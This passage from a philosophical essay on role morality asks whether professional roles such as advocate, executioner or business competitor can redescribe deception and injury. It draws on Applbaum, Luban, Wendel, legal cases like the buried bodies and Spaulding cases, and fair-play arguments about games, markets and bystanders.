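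He replies that an act can have several true descriptions, and that a practice adds descriptions without removing any. A pitcher who strikes out a batter is also throwing a ball. A lawyer who persuades a jury of something she thinks false is practicing zealous advocacy, and she is also deliberately causing a belief she thinks false. Only the first description requires trials to exist, because people can deceive each other without a court. The redescription argument mistakenly treats everything the lawyer does as existing only within the practice.

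Critics can therefore object to an act without objecting to the whole practice. Someone can think that courts should let lawyers question opponents before trial and still condemn the Dalkon Shield lawyers for humiliating the women who sued. Luban and Wendel compare this to a casual ball game in which a player hits a home run through a nearby window. The hit counts as a home run, but it also broke a window, and if the window's owner isn't playing, the player can't answer her complaint by pointing to the score.

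A defender might say that calling advocacy deception is true but misses the point, like calling a banknote a piece of paper. Searle accepted that someone could describe a game or a trial in purely physical terms, but he denied that the description would be adequate. Whether a description is adequate, though, depends on what we want to know. If a home run breaks a window, we need to know about the window to decide whether the player owes anyone money, even though it doesn't affect the score. "Deception" also differs from a purely physical description because it identifies exactly what the person deceived would object to.

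Surgery looks like a better example for the defender, since the same cut would be maiming in a street fight. But surgery differs from maiming because it is meant to heal the person being cut, who has normally agreed to it, and not because the hospital's rules allow it. Suppose the rules also allowed surgeons to remove a kidney from any healthy visitor whose tissue matched a patient's. A surgeon who did so would be following the rules, but she would still be maiming the visitor.

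Some wrongs exist only because an institution does, and a role can change whether an act counts as one of them. Rawls points out that stealing presupposes the institution of property. A bailiff who tows away a debtor's car under a valid court order is not stealing it, because the law that gives the debtor ownership of the car also sets the limits of that ownership. Deceit and injury don't depend on an institution in this way.

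The strappado, a torture used in Renaissance Florence, shows that rules can do little to change an injury. The torturer hoisted the victim by the arms until they nearly came out of their sockets. Applbaum notes that rules governed the procedure, and that Machiavelli, who went through it six times, implied in his prison sonnets that victims could protest if the torturer hoisted them too high. The rules could show whether the torturer had gone too far by the standards of his job, but a victim still had a complaint even if the torturer had followed every rule.

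### The bar's definition of dishonesty

Some of Applbaum's readers thought lying was a bad example because the legal profession's rules forbid it. The American Bar Association's Model Rules make it misconduct for a lawyer to engage in "dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation". Applbaum answered that these words already had narrower meanings under the detailed rules, as they stood in 1998, than they have elsewhere.

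The rules prohibited false statements only about law and "material" fact, and an official comment explained that statements about what a client would accept as a settlement ordinarily didn't count as material. So a lawyer whose client would take $60,000 could, without breaking this rule, tell the other side that the client would never take less than $100,000. Applbaum asks why anyone would make such statements if nobody took them seriously. The definition of fraud also excluded failing to tell someone relevant information. A lawyer could reveal a client's planned crime only if it threatened imminent death or serious bodily harm, so one who knew of a coming financial fraud apparently had to keep quiet. Applbaum concludes that lawyers who aren't liars by their profession's definition might still be liars in the ordinary sense.

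His question about settlement talk has a partial answer. Negotiators may say such things because refusing to name a figure would be revealing, and a listener who discounts the figure may still be unsure by how much. But this only explains why the tactic works, and it works by leaving the listener with a less accurate idea of what the client would accept.

In 2003 the American Bar Association changed its confidentiality rule to let lawyers reveal some financial frauds. The new rule could not change whether investors who had lost their savings under the old one had been misled.

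### Whether the office acts and not the person

The "no-hands" version of the argument redescribes the actor rather than the act. Hobbes gave an early form of it in *Leviathan* (1651). He held that if someone who has covenanted to obey another breaks the law of nature at that person's command, the wrong belongs to the one who gave the command. Luban and Wendel quote a similar modern claim from Charles Fried, who wrote that when a lawyer works within the legal system and the system does damage, "the wrong is wholly institutional".

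Hobbes's view at least leaves a person to answer for the wrong, while Fried's leaves the victim with only an institution to complain to. But Hobbes's view depends on the covenant being binding, and a promise to wrong a third person is not binding.

There is some truth in the idea that offices act. When a judge signs an eviction order, the court has evicted the tenant, and the order stays in force if the judge retires the next day. We need to refer to the office to say who is bound by the order and who can revoke it. But the judge also signed the order, and Applbaum holds that descriptions of actors persist just as descriptions of acts do, so both statements are true. An office also can't do anything until a person decides to act in it. If Sanson had resigned, the office of executioner would still have existed, but it couldn't have released the blade until somebody else took the job.

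The no-hands view would also deny credit to people who act in roles. If their offices alone acted, the citizens of Roland would have nothing to be proud of.

Even writers who give professional duties a lot of weight reject the view. *Lawyer Shaming* (Wendel 2022) discusses an attempt by the Lincoln Project, a group led by Republican critics of Donald Trump, to publicly shame law firms that worked for his campaign after the 2020 election. Most of the profession responded that nobody should blame lawyers for their clients. Wendel thinks lawyers often have a complete defence, because it is valuable for even the worst clients to have legal help. But he insists that they must be ready to give that defence, since ordinary morality still applies to them and can leave them with good reason for regret, guilt or shame. Lawyers would have no reason for these feelings if the office alone had acted.

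### When the other person shares the conventions

A role most plausibly changes what an act is when that depends on how other people understand the act. An actor playing Iago tells Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful, but we don't have to excuse him for lying, because everyone in the theatre knows that he isn't asserting anything.

A bluff at cards is harder to classify. A player who raises on a worthless hand wants the others to think it is strong and therefore fold. Applbaum says that deception is presumptively wrong when it aims to bend another person's will, but he exempts false beliefs induced in art or play without influencing the will. A bluff is play, but it doesn't fit the exemption because it aims to influence the will. It seems innocent because the others know that a raise may mean nothing and are free to bluff in return. So they have no complaint, perhaps because they consented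 or because the game is fair to them, but the bluff may still be deceptive.

Courtroom advocacy seems closer to the bluff than to the stage lie. Markovits (2003) says in *Legal Ethics from the Lawyer's Point of View* that lawyers may not offer testimony they know to be false, but must present plausible accounts they don't believe and try to undermine witnesses they think are truthful. He calls this lying, cheating and abusing, and admits that the words are tendentious. Luban (2010) replies in *Review of Daniel Markovits, A Modern Legal Ethics* that ordinary morality tolerates some of these practices in highly adversarial settings.

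Luban's reply is plausible for two experienced lawyers arguing before a judge, since all three know that advocates argue for whoever hired them. But it doesn't support the redescription argument, which holds that ordinary morality doesn't apply to the lawyers' conduct. If Luban is right, ordinary morality does apply and permits what they do.

The case gets weaker when the person affected doesn't share the conventions. Suppose an insurer's lawyer is negotiating with an injured cyclist who has no lawyer. He has authority to pay $40,000 but tells her that the company will never go above $10,000. Another lawyer would recognize this as an opening move, but the cyclist believes him and settles. The bar's comment about settlement talk relies on "generally accepted conventions in negotiation", but she has never accepted them and may not know they exist, and the lawyer may even be counting on that.

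Sometimes a professional harms someone other than the person she is speaking to. If a defence lawyer hints that her client's lodger stole the jewellery, the jurors may know how far to discount an advocate's hints, but the lodger may still lose his job when his employer reads about the trial. The jurors' understanding affects whether she has deceived them, but not whether she has harmed the lodger.

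Physical harm depends even less on what people understand. Suppose Arista, having won the new disposal law for Bono, has his waste put in the ground near the border, and it reaches the farmer's well. In Roland this is licensed disposal, and Arista is serving her client. But the waste is as toxic as it was before the law passed, and the farmer falls ill from drinking the water. Applbaum includes "poisoning" among the words a professional might try to replace with "fulfilling professional responsibilities".

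Arista could fairly object that "poisoning" suggests she wanted to make someone ill, when she only wanted to save Bono money. But people can do things they don't intend, as the ball player did when he broke the window. If nobody yet knows whether the waste will reach the well, it is more accurate to say she is exposing the farmer to a risk of poisoning, and that is true even though she has a licence. There may be a good reason to let her do it, but it would have to be a reason for exposing the farmer to that risk.

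## Lawyers and the harms of partisan advocacy

If an act of advocacy can still be an act of deceit or injury, lawyers need some reason why they may do it. Legal ethicists have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly by attacking or defending what they call the standard conception of the lawyer's role. It has three principles, which Luban and Wendel list:

- Partisanship: the lawyer zealously pursues the client's lawful interests.
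- Neutrality: the lawyer takes no side on whether the client's ends are morally good.
- Non-accountability: the lawyer is exempt from moral criticism for having helped someone else act immorally.

The legal scholar Murray Schwartz stated the principle of non-accountability in 1978, writing that an advocate is not accountable, even morally, "for the means used or the ends achieved" (quoted by Stier in *Legal Ethics*). A bar association can write partisanship and neutrality into its rules and discipline lawyers who fall short of them. It can't do the same with non-accountability, which is a claim about what the rest of us are entitled to think of lawyers and so needs an argument.

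Stier denies that the conception is standard. She accepts that some lawyers do evil things in the name of lawyering, but thinks the profession's rules leave them plenty of room to act on their own moral values. Luban read the same rules and concluded that partisanship and non-accountability are among their main themes. Whoever is right, many lawyers have acted on the conception, including two in a case that American law schools have taught for decades.

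### The buried bodies case

In the summer of 1973, Robert Garrow attacked a group of young campers in upstate New York and killed one of them, Philip Domblewski. The police caught him after a twelve-day manhunt. He asked for Frank Armani, a Syracuse lawyer who had represented him on earlier charges. Armani had never handled a murder case, so he brought in a friend, Francis Belge.

Armani described what followed in *The Buried Bodies Case* (Lerman, Armani and colleagues 2007). Garrow would not talk about other crimes until Armani hypnotized him and suggested that he could relieve his guilt by speaking to Belge. He then told Belge where he had left the bodies of Susan Petz and Alicia Hauck, two young women he had killed. Armani said the lawyers went to look mainly because Petz might still be alive. They found her body in an abandoned mineshaft, and in September Belge found Hauck's in a Syracuse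 cemetery. They photographed the remains and told nobody.

Both families still hoped to find their daughters alive. Hauck's father worked at the courthouse, and when he came to Armani's office, Armani left by the back door because he didn't trust himself to face him. Petz's father came from Illinois to see Armani. The lawyers offered to reveal where the bodies were as part of a plea bargain, but the prosecutors refused. In June 1974 Garrow, who was pleading insanity, admitted the other killings on the witness stand, and the public realized that his lawyers had known of them for about nine months.

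Their colleagues deserted them, their practices dried up, and their families had to leave town for a time. They received death threats, and someone left a gutted fish wrapped in newspaper on the front seat of Armani's car. A grand jury indicted Belge, though not Armani, under public health laws that require a decent burial and the reporting of certain deaths. In *People v. Belge* (1975), the Onondaga County Court dismissed the indictment. Judge Ormand Gale reasoned that a lawyer who can't get all the facts can give the client only "half of a defense". He added that his task would have been much more difficult if the grand jury had charged Belge with obstructing justice. The appeal court upheld the dismissal but expressed "serious concern" about an absolute privilege and left the ethical questions open. A disciplinary investigation also cleared both men.

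Many lawyers now regard them as heroes. Russell is inclined to think they did the right thing, but he quotes a victim's parent who was "pretty horrified" to learn that law schools present them as models, and who thought the victims should have counted at least as much as the client.

The lawyers did not kill anyone, and the news they withheld could not have saved either young woman. But a hiker who found a missing girl's body and let her parents go on searching for nine months would wrong them badly. If Armani and Belge did not wrong the young women's parents, something about defending Garrow must explain why.

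### Friendship, autonomy and legitimate law

Charles Fried's 1976 defence of partisan advocacy begins with people's freedom to care more about some people than others. Fried wrote that we may "reserve a portion of our concern and bestow it where we will" (quoted in Kennedy 2025). People do this for their friends, and Fried thought a lawyer was a "special-purpose" friend, who owes the client a friend's devotion, but only in legal matters. On his view, if I may help a friend when a stranger needs help more, a lawyer may do the same for a client.

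Edward Dauer and Arthur Leff replied the next year that a lawyer serves some people by treating everyone else "the way bureaucracies treat all people". Their complaint points to the main weakness in the analogy. Friendship, like parenthood, gives people a lot of freedom to favour someone when they help, but very little to hurt others. If an old friend of Garrow's had known where the bodies were, we would expect him to tell the parents, and we would think badly of him if he kept quiet out of loyalty. If Armani was right to keep quiet, the reason must be something lawyers do that friends don't.

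Pepper (1986), in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role*, appeals instead to the autonomy of clients. The law gives people powers to make wills, form companies and bring lawsuits, but most people can't use these powers without a lawyer. If lawyers turned away every client whose plans they disliked, people's freedom would depend on their lawyers' moral views, a situation Pepper called an oligarchy of lawyers. Wasserstrom had asked whether a lawyer should refuse to draft a will for a woman who is disinheriting her children because they opposed the Vietnam War. Pepper's argument seems right in this case, because the money is hers and it would be strange if she had to find a lawyer who shared her politics before she could leave it as she liked. Norman Spaulding (2003), in *Reinterpreting Professional Identity*, similarly argues that holding lawyers to account for their clients' aims would center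 the role on the lawyer's own concerns.

Luban answered Pepper in *The Lysistratian Prerogative* (1986). Even if it is good that people decide for themselves whether to lie, he argued, it doesn't follow that their lies are good or that anyone should help with them. We also have to consider what the client's choice does to other people, who have their own lives to run. The disinherited children had no claim to their mother's money, whereas the women who sued over the Dalkon Shield had a strong claim not to be humiliated. Pepper himself saw another difficulty. He held that the law limits what lawyers may do for clients, but American lawyers learn to think of the law as uncertain and easy to manipulate, so a skilled lawyer can often move the limit. He thought the most promising remedy was for lawyers to discuss the morality of a plan with the client.

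Dare and Wendel base the lawyer's permission on the legitimacy of the law as a settlement among people who disagree about justice. Both limit the lawyer to protecting the client's legal rights, which for Wendel rules out exploiting a judge's mistake or a loophole just because it helps the client. Their view improves on Fried's and Pepper's because the other side lives under the same law, and so has some reason to respect the client's legal rights but much less to care about the client's friendships or plans.

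But a person can have a legal right to do something and still be wrong to do it. Suppose a landlord is entitled to evict a family on Christmas Eve. The law's legitimacy is a good reason for the police not to stop him, and perhaps for the family to leave peacefully, but it doesn't make the eviction decent or settle whether a lawyer should suggest that date. Wendel accepts that a lawyer who harms someone by obeying the law may have something to make amends for. He suggests that she might do so by working against injustice elsewhere in the system, which could be admirable but wouldn't help the family.

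Markovits concedes more than the others by saying outright that lawyers lie and cheat. He allows that a fair division of labour might justify this to everyone, but thinks a lawyer who values honesty would still have to ask whether she was betraying her own ideals. In his view, she can keep her integrity if she sees her work as a kind of fidelity, setting aside her own judgment so that someone who could not speak for himself is heard. He doubts that the modern profession can still sustain this ideal. Even if it could, integrity concerns the lawyer's relation to her own values, so it would not justify her conduct to a truthful witness whom she had made to look like a liar.

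### Luban's four steps

Most lawyers who face such a complaint appeal to the adversary system. The system assigns each side an advocate who argues only for that side, so they say the advocate can't also be responsible for protecting the other side. Luban calls this the adversary system excuse, and his *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) is largely an examination of it. Despite the name, lawyers usually use it to claim that they did nothing wrong.

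Luban thought the excuse could be no better than the adversary system itself. He considered the claims that courtroom contests are the best way to find the truth, that they protect people's rights, that they are valuable in themselves and that society depends on them. He rejected them all as general defences of partisanship. But he did not think that roles count for nothing, and he set out how a good institution could justify an act that would otherwise be wrong. Wasserman quotes the four steps:

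1. The institution does moral good.
2. The institution's structure requires the role.
3. The role requires certain obligations.
4. The obligations require this act.

The person in the role then weighs the resulting justification against the harm the act would do.

Luban's example is a logistics officer at a famine-relief charity who has to keep quiet about a murder planned for that night, or lose the trucks she needs to take food to a remote village. Her silence passes all four steps because the charity saves many innocent lives, it needs someone to arrange transport, whoever does this must obtain trucks, and this time obtaining them requires silence.

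Luban then imagined an anthropologist in the same village, on a research team whose work also depends on keeping quiet about the murder. Her institution does some good by adding to human knowledge. It needs researchers, they have an obligation to carry out the research, and that night the research requires silence. She can go through the same four steps as the logistics officer. But no gain in anthropological knowledge is worth a man's life, and Luban concluded that she had to warn him.

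The two women therefore reach different answers only because food for a starving village matters more than a piece of research. The steps connect an act to the good an institution does, but they don't add to that good. Anyone who thinks it wrong to sacrifice an innocent man even to save many others will also reject the logistics officer's reasoning.

### What one disclosure would cost

Luban applied the four steps to Armani and Belge. Their duty of confidentiality required silence, an adequate criminal defence requires confidentiality, and criminal defence protects individuals against the state. Wasserman objects that "required" means something different here than in the logistics officer's case. If she had spoken, she would have lost the trucks, and people the food would have saved would have died. Armani and Belge had to keep silent only in the sense that speaking would have breached their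 duty. If they had spoken, criminal defence in New York would probably have gone on much as before.

Suppose that in 100,000 criminal cases a year, confidentiality prevents 1,000 wrongful convictions, because defendants tell their lawyers things that turn out to matter. That is an average of one-hundredth of a wrongful conviction prevented per case. But if one lawyer gives away a secret, the other 99,999 keep quiet, and hardly any defendants hear about the leak, the practice will still prevent about 1,000. The average therefore doesn't show that her leak would cause one-hundredth of a wrongful conviction, and she can't justify her silence by claiming a share of the good that the whole practice does.

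Wasserman suggests that the lawyers might have tipped off the police without Garrow suspecting them. Their defenders could reply that the leak would have become known. Wasserman's suggestion seems optimistic, since Garrow had told the lawyers where to look and the case was on the front pages. Defendants all over the state might have learned that lawyers reveal what their clients tell them.

They could also say that lawyers who decide case by case will often decide badly. A defence lawyer deals with the same prosecutors every week and may be tempted to accommodate them. Wasserman agrees that this could be a good reason for a legislature to impose a strict rule. But a legislature affects what thousands of lawyers do, while a lawyer in Armani's position decides only what she will do. Even after reminding herself that she may be biased, she still has to choose. If she can see that speaking would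 do much good and almost no damage, the benefits of the general practice give her little reason to stay silent.

Wasserman thinks Armani and Belge may still have been justified. If they led Garrow to confide in them by promising to keep his secrets, they owed him silence whether or not the adversary system is good. This fits the reasons Armani gave. He had never read the code of legal ethics when the case began, but he had sworn to keep his clients' secrets when he joined the bar, and he considered that oath sacred.

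The promise gives the lawyers an ordinary moral reason that anyone who had made it would share. How far a promise binds us depends partly on what keeping it would do to other people. I may have to keep a friend's secret if doing so would distress a third person, but not if it would lead to his death. A promise might be strong enough to justify leaving parents waiting for news of daughters who are already dead, but it would hardly have justified silence if the lawyers had found Susan Petz alive in the mineshaft. Pepper cites several legal scholars who drew the line there, including Albert Alschuler.

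### Criminal defence and other legal work

Luban thought full partisanship was justified mainly in criminal defence. The accused faces an opponent with police, prosecutors and the power to imprison him, and a zealous lawyer makes the contest less unequal. Luban thought defendants should get more protection than strict accuracy would require, because an overreaching state endangers everybody.

A defence lawyer who wins an acquittal for someone she believes is guilty may also have less to justify than people suppose. Wasserman points out that jurors who believe a defendant is guilty also acquit him if they have a reasonable doubt, and we don't say that they have wronged the victim. It is wrong to imprison people unless their guilt is nearly certain, and the lawyer, like the jurors, helps prevent this.

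These arguments are about the state, but a defence lawyer can also hurt people who have none of its power. Stier mentions the "horror stories" of lawyers who brutally cross-examine rape victims. The inequality between the accused and the state is a good reason to test the prosecution's evidence hard, including the victim's account, but a much weaker reason to shame her about her past so that she, or the next victim, will be afraid to testify.

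In most civil cases both parties are private, and extra protection for one means less for the other. Luban thinks the adversary system is justified in such cases only pragmatically, because a society like the United States has no better way of settling disputes. If the first of the four steps shows only this, the resulting justification for the lawyer's act will also be weak. He allows that full partisanship may be justified for poor or vulnerable clients against powerful institutions. On that reasoning, the women injured by the Dalkon Shield had a better claim to a zealous lawyer than the company did.

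Civil lawyers often answer that their opponents use the same tactics and that it would be foolish to give them up alone. Wasserman grants that this excuses a good deal of delay and deception, though he adds that lawyers who rely on it may have to work for rules that would stop both sides from using such tactics. But the argument doesn't justify harming a person who has no lawyer in the case and isn't using any tactics.

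The adversary system has even less to do with legal advice. Suppose a company asks its lawyer whether it may legally dump a solvent in a river, and the lawyer finds a clever reading of the statute that allows it. In court, an opposing lawyer would attack that reading and a judge would rule on it, but in the lawyer's office nobody speaks for the people downstream, who don't know about the conversation. Wendel therefore gives lawyers less freedom to rely on strained readings of the law when they advise than when they litigate.

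Russell discusses a tobacco lobbyist in the film *Thank You for Smoking* who tells his young son that even a murderer deserves a fair defence, and that "multi-national corporations" do too. But the tobacco company isn't facing prison, and Russell doubts that helping it make more money is nearly as valuable as a fair trial. The lobbyist claims the same freedom as a defence lawyer, although the facts that justify hers are absent in his case.

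### Secrets that endanger other people

In 1956 David Spaulding, who was 20, was injured in a collision while riding in a car driven by John Zimmerman. He sued, and a doctor who examined him for the defence found a potentially fatal aneurysm in his aorta, which the crash might have caused. His own doctors had missed it. The defence lawyers settled the case for $6,500 without telling him. Spaulding learned of the aneurysm about two years later, at a check-up for the army reserve, and had surgery. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962) the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a decision to reopen the settlement. But it relied on the fact that he had been a minor, whose settlement needed a court's approval, and did not find that the lawyers had any duty to tell him about his condition.

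Spaulding had brought the lawsuit and had a lawyer, so he was not an outsider to it. But someone who sues over a car accident doesn't agree to let the other side leave him to die of an injury it knows about. The lawyers' silence protected only money, most of it presumably the insurers'. Pepper's appeal to the client's autonomy doesn't justify their silence either, because Roger Cramton and Lori Knowles, who investigated the case decades later, found that the lawyers had apparently never asked Zimmerman what he wanted.

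A client's secret kept Alton Logan in prison, though Logan had nothing to do with the client. In January 1982 a gunman killed a security guard at a McDonald's in Chicago, and the police arrested Logan. Soon afterwards Andrew Wilson told his lawyers, Dale Coventry and Jamie Kunz, that he was the killer. They were public defenders representing him on charges of murdering two police officers. They wrote down that Logan was innocent, signed the statement before a notary and locked it in a metal box. A jury convicted Logan, and he received a life sentence. Wilson had agreed that his lawyers could reveal his confession after his death. He died in November 2007, they came forward the following January, and Logan left prison that April after 26 years.

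Coventry and Kunz were defending Wilson against the state, as in Luban's strongest case, and he was facing the death penalty. If they had spoken in 1982, they might have helped to get him executed. This was a serious reason for silence, though it became weaker after he received a life sentence. But confidentiality in criminal defence is supposed to be justified because it protects individuals from the power of the state, and the lawyers' silence denied that protection to Logan, an innocent man whom the state had locked up.

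Logan gained little from lawyers' duty of confidentiality. His own lawyers had to keep his secrets, which makes him less of an outsider than the farmer across the border from Roland, but he was innocent and had nothing to hide. He lost 26 years because someone else's lawyers kept silent.

Under the rules common at the time, a lawyer could reveal a client's secrets to collect a fee, but no exception clearly covered the imprisonment of an innocent man. In 2002 the American Bar Association widened the exceptions in its model rule on confidentiality, Rule 1.6. A lawyer may now reveal what she reasonably believes necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", whether or not the client is committing a crime. The defence lawyers in Spaulding's case could have used this exception to warn him. It would less clearly have helped Logan, since imprisonment may not count as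 bodily harm. States can change the model rule when they adopt it, and Massachusetts has added an exception for wrongful execution or imprisonment.

The legal scholar Thomas Morgan said the buried bodies case contributed to the exception for death and injury, because people kept asking what the lawyers should have done if the girls had been alive. He gave much of the credit for the change to Monroe Freedman, one of the best-known defenders of zealous advocacy. Armani also thought that danger to life came first, and said of his family's safety that "Nothing goes before that." When Garrow escaped from prison, the police found a list in his cell with both lawyers' names on it. Armani, who no longer represented him, told them how Garrow had hidden during the first manhunt. The police found Garrow and shot him dead after he opened fire.

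So even the profession and some of its most committed advocates don't believe that a lawyer's role excludes every claim of the people her silence endangers. A defender of the shielding model could say that a lawyer who uses the exception is still following the rules of her role. But that implies that keeping quiet about an aneurysm was right until the bar changed its rule, and wrong, or at least optional, afterwards. It is much more plausible that Spaulding had a claim to a warning all along and the bar was slow to recognize it.

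The exception still falls well short of what someone in danger might ask for, because it permits lawyers to disclose but doesn't require them to. A few states, including Illinois, have made disclosure compulsory. The official comment gives the example of a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. If people who drink the water are likely to become gravely ill, the lawyer may tell the authorities, but she doesn't break the rule if she stays silent.

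There may be good reasons not to discipline lawyers who stay silent, since they often have to guess how likely the harm is. But those reasons don't support the claim that their silence is morally permissible. And because these lawyers are allowed to speak, they, like the tobacco lobbyist, can't say that their role gave them no choice. Under the present rule, the bar could not have disciplined Zimmerman's lawyers for keeping quiet, but the lawyers could not have told Spaulding that their duty to their client required it.

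## Why permissions inside a game do not reach bystanders

A boxer who knocks out his opponent with a punch to the jaw wins the fight, but if he leans over the ropes and does the same to a spectator, he commits an assault. This is true even if the punch and the injury are identical and the spectator came hoping to see a knockout. Lawyers who call a trial a contest, and executives who call business a game, are relying on whatever makes it permissible to punch the opponent.

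Unlike the spectator, the opponent expected to be punched, could be punched under the rules, had agreed to fight, and was trying to punch the other man. These differences don't all matter equally.

### Expecting a punch and agreeing to it

Applbaum pairs the arguments that adversaries use, because people easily mistake a weak claim for a stronger one that resembles it. A campaign strategist defending a smear might say that politicians expect their opponents to slander them and that voters expect candidates to deceive them. She may be right, but it doesn't follow that politicians and voters consent. People who ride a train line known for pickpockets expect thieves and may carry less cash, but they haven't given the thieves permission to steal.

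Sherwood, in *A lie is a lie*, describes a salesman, Zach, who falsely tells a customer, Abe, that other buyers want the machine and that his boss won't allow a discount. They later agree on 20 per cent off. Sherwood notes that many people consider such bluffing permissible because it is normal. But its being normal only gives Abe a reason to be on his guard. If expecting a bluff were enough to make it permissible, a profession could give itself new permissions by behaving badly until everybody got used to it.

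A rule that allows a punch is not enough to make the punch morally permissible. If a boxing commission allowed fighters to hit anyone in the front row, a fighter who did so would keep his licence, but the spectator he hit would have the same complaint as if the rule didn't exist.

### What consent requires

Consent better explains the difference between the opponent and the spectator. A reader asked AskPhilosophers how agreeing on rules could make it all right to kick a football hard at someone's face. The philosopher Douglas Burnham replied that boxing is an even clearer case and that the usual answer is consent, since a boxer who agrees to take part agrees to let his opponent hit him. *Foundations of a Non-Individualist Morality*, a chapter on the ethics of war, more generally treats accepting social rules as a possible waiver of rights, which might put soldiers in a position like that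 of boxers.

The rules still matter because they tell a boxer what he is agreeing to. In 1983 Luis Resto beat Billy Collins Jr. in New York after Resto's trainer had removed some of the padding from his gloves. A jury later convicted Resto and the trainer of assault. Collins had agreed to let Resto hit him, but only with proper gloves.

Suppose the commission prints its front-row rule on the tickets. A woman who buys a front-row seat might then consent to the risk of a punch, but only if she knows about the rule, so small print on the back isn't enough. She also needs a real way to refuse, such as a seat further back at a similar price, and she must be free from undue pressure, such as a threat from her employer to sack her unless she sits there. A passer-by in the street has bought no ticket, so there is nothing he could have consented to.

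People can consent without saying so, which philosophers call tacit consent. If the announcer warns that anyone who stays in the front row accepts the rule, and gives people time to move, staying may count as agreement. Tacit consent has to meet the same conditions as spoken consent, and the person must also face a clear choice in which doing nothing counts as an answer. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, observes that most people in cooperative schemes go along with them, taking the benefits and carrying the burdens. He denies that this is consent unless they are responding to a clear choice.

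David Hume had already made a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. Hume wrote that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Someone who buys food because she has to eat, or who answers a lawsuit because she would otherwise lose her house, hasn't consented to the tactics of grocers or lawyers either. Applbaum concludes that arguments from consent either fail to justify sharp tactics or require conditions that actual practices are unlikely to meet.

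### From a duty to do one's share to a permission

Applbaum finds more promise in the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated in 1955. Hart argued that when people carry on a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their freedom, those who have obeyed the rules have a right to similar obedience from those who have benefited.

Rawls gave a fuller version in 1964, which Simmons quotes. He imagined a just and mutually beneficial scheme that works only if nearly everyone cooperates. Cooperating requires some sacrifice from each person, but someone could enjoy the benefits without making it. Rawls held that anyone who has accepted the benefits has a duty to do his part.

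An example from Simmons shows how this differs from consent. The tap water in a neighbourhood has turned yellow, so the residents vote to dig a well. Jones announces that nothing could make him consent, and he pays nothing. Once the well is working, he takes water home from it every night. He has agreed to nothing, but he owes his neighbours a share of the cost because he has helped himself to what they paid for.

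Hart and Rawls used the principle to explain duties. Applbaum, in a 1996 paper and then in *Ethics for Adversaries*, used it to establish a permission that would not otherwise exist. The step from duty to permission is easiest to see in poker. Bluffing is part of what makes the game worth playing, and a game that lets you bluff also lets other people bluff you. Suppose a player has won $200 by bluffing on weak hands and then objects when somebody bluffs her. She wants a game with bluffing but wants other people to bear the losses. If fairness requires her to take her share of those losses, she has no claim against being bluffed, so the player who bluffs her doesn't wrong her.

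This reasoning covers only the burdens that are part of the scheme. Jones's neighbours can ask him to help pay for the well, but they can't make him risk his life repairing the pump, however much water he has drunk.

A game's permissions also cover only its players. In a passage quoted in Martin's *Rivalité et marchés* (2012), Applbaum says that the game must leave players better off and that they must voluntarily seek its benefits. He says it is "too quick" to call all consumers, voters and litigants players, because many of them meet neither condition.

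Poker among friends easily meets both conditions. A lawsuit may meet them when two large companies sue each other every few years and both prefer courts that work this way. The women who sued over the Dalkon Shield sought compensation from the courts for their injuries, but a contest in which the other side could humiliate them hardly left them better off. A defendant may not have sought anything from the courts.

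Markets also include both players and bystanders. Two supermarkets competing for the same shoppers are players, but a man with diabetes who buys insulin from the only pharmacy in town isn't. He is in the market because he needs insulin, and he gets no benefit from competition because the pharmacy has no competitors.

Fairness among players has little bearing on how they may treat anyone else. Rawls required the scheme to be just, but Simmons doubts that it must be, because the principle seems to have force even among criminals. If three burglars agree to take turns driving, and one takes his share of the loot but then refuses to drive when his turn comes, he may well have cheated the other two. But their arrangement gives none of them permission to enter the house. Rawls's version wouldn't give them permission either, since a scheme that robs outsiders isn't just.

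In *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, Tosi calls the principle transactional, meaning that it gives people special rights and duties because of how they have interacted. In *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority*, he argues that it can establish authority as well as duties. That makes Applbaum's new use of the principle less surprising, but authority or permission that arises this way still depends on a person's dealings with the scheme.

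### Whether business is like poker

Albert Carr made the best-known comparison of business to a game in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (Harvard Business Review, 1968). According to the extracts in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he wrote that business has "the impersonal character of a game" and its own ethics. He said nobody expects people to play poker by "the ethical principles preached in churches", and he thought most bluffing in business reflected no worse on the bluffer than bluffing in poker does.

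A course outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, separates Carr's factual claims from his moral ones. The factual claims are that ordinary business practices break ordinary moral rules, that many business people accept these practices, and that a firm can't succeed without them. Even if true, these claims show only what business people expect and approve of. To show that a business bluff is permissible in the way a poker bluff is, Carr must also show that the person being bluffed is a player.

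A rival firm is usually a participant in the game. Suppose a furniture maker hints that it is about to cut its prices, hoping to discourage a competitor from building a factory. The competitor chose the business, profits from being free to compete, and probably drops similar hints itself.

Suppliers vary more in how easily they can call a buyer's bluff. A steel company with forty customers can sell elsewhere. A chicken farmer who has borrowed heavily to build sheds to one processor's specifications may have nobody else to sell to. If the processor falsely threatens to drop him unless he accepts a lower price, he can't risk refusing.

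Employees may be players when they negotiate their pay, but much less so once they start work. Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, distinguishes market dealings, which are competitive, from dealings inside a firm, where people are supposed to cooperate. A footballer may feint to fool the opposing goalkeeper, but he shouldn't deceive his own. Likewise, a manager can't defend it as a bluff if he tells his staff the ventilation is working when he knows it isn't. Martin similarly thinks the permission to act as a rival applies neither inside a cooperative group, such as a firm or a team, nor outside the competition.

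Whether a customer is a player depends a lot on the purchase. Someone who enjoys haggling over used cars may be a player, and he can leave without buying. A parent buying infant formula relies on the label and cannot bluff in return.

The firm's neighbour is the least like a poker player, because she may never have bought, sold or negotiated anything with the firm whose smoke drifts over her garden. Heath compares healthy markets to football, but his defence of them has a condition. A review of his book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* quotes him as saying that firms would have no further social responsibility for the environment if they "fully internalized all costs" and charged consumers the full price. A firm internalizes a cost by bearing it, so a firm that leaves its neighbour with the smoke doesn't meet that condition.

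### Two firms and a town

Suppose two fertilizer companies, Alder and Birch, are competing for a contract worth $40 million to the winner before bidding costs. Each spends $10 million on its bid and has an even chance of winning, so each gains $10 million on average (half of $40 million, less the $10 million bid). Both have signed their trade association's rules, which let them hide their costs, hire each other's engineers, and run their plants above normal pressure to show how much they can produce.

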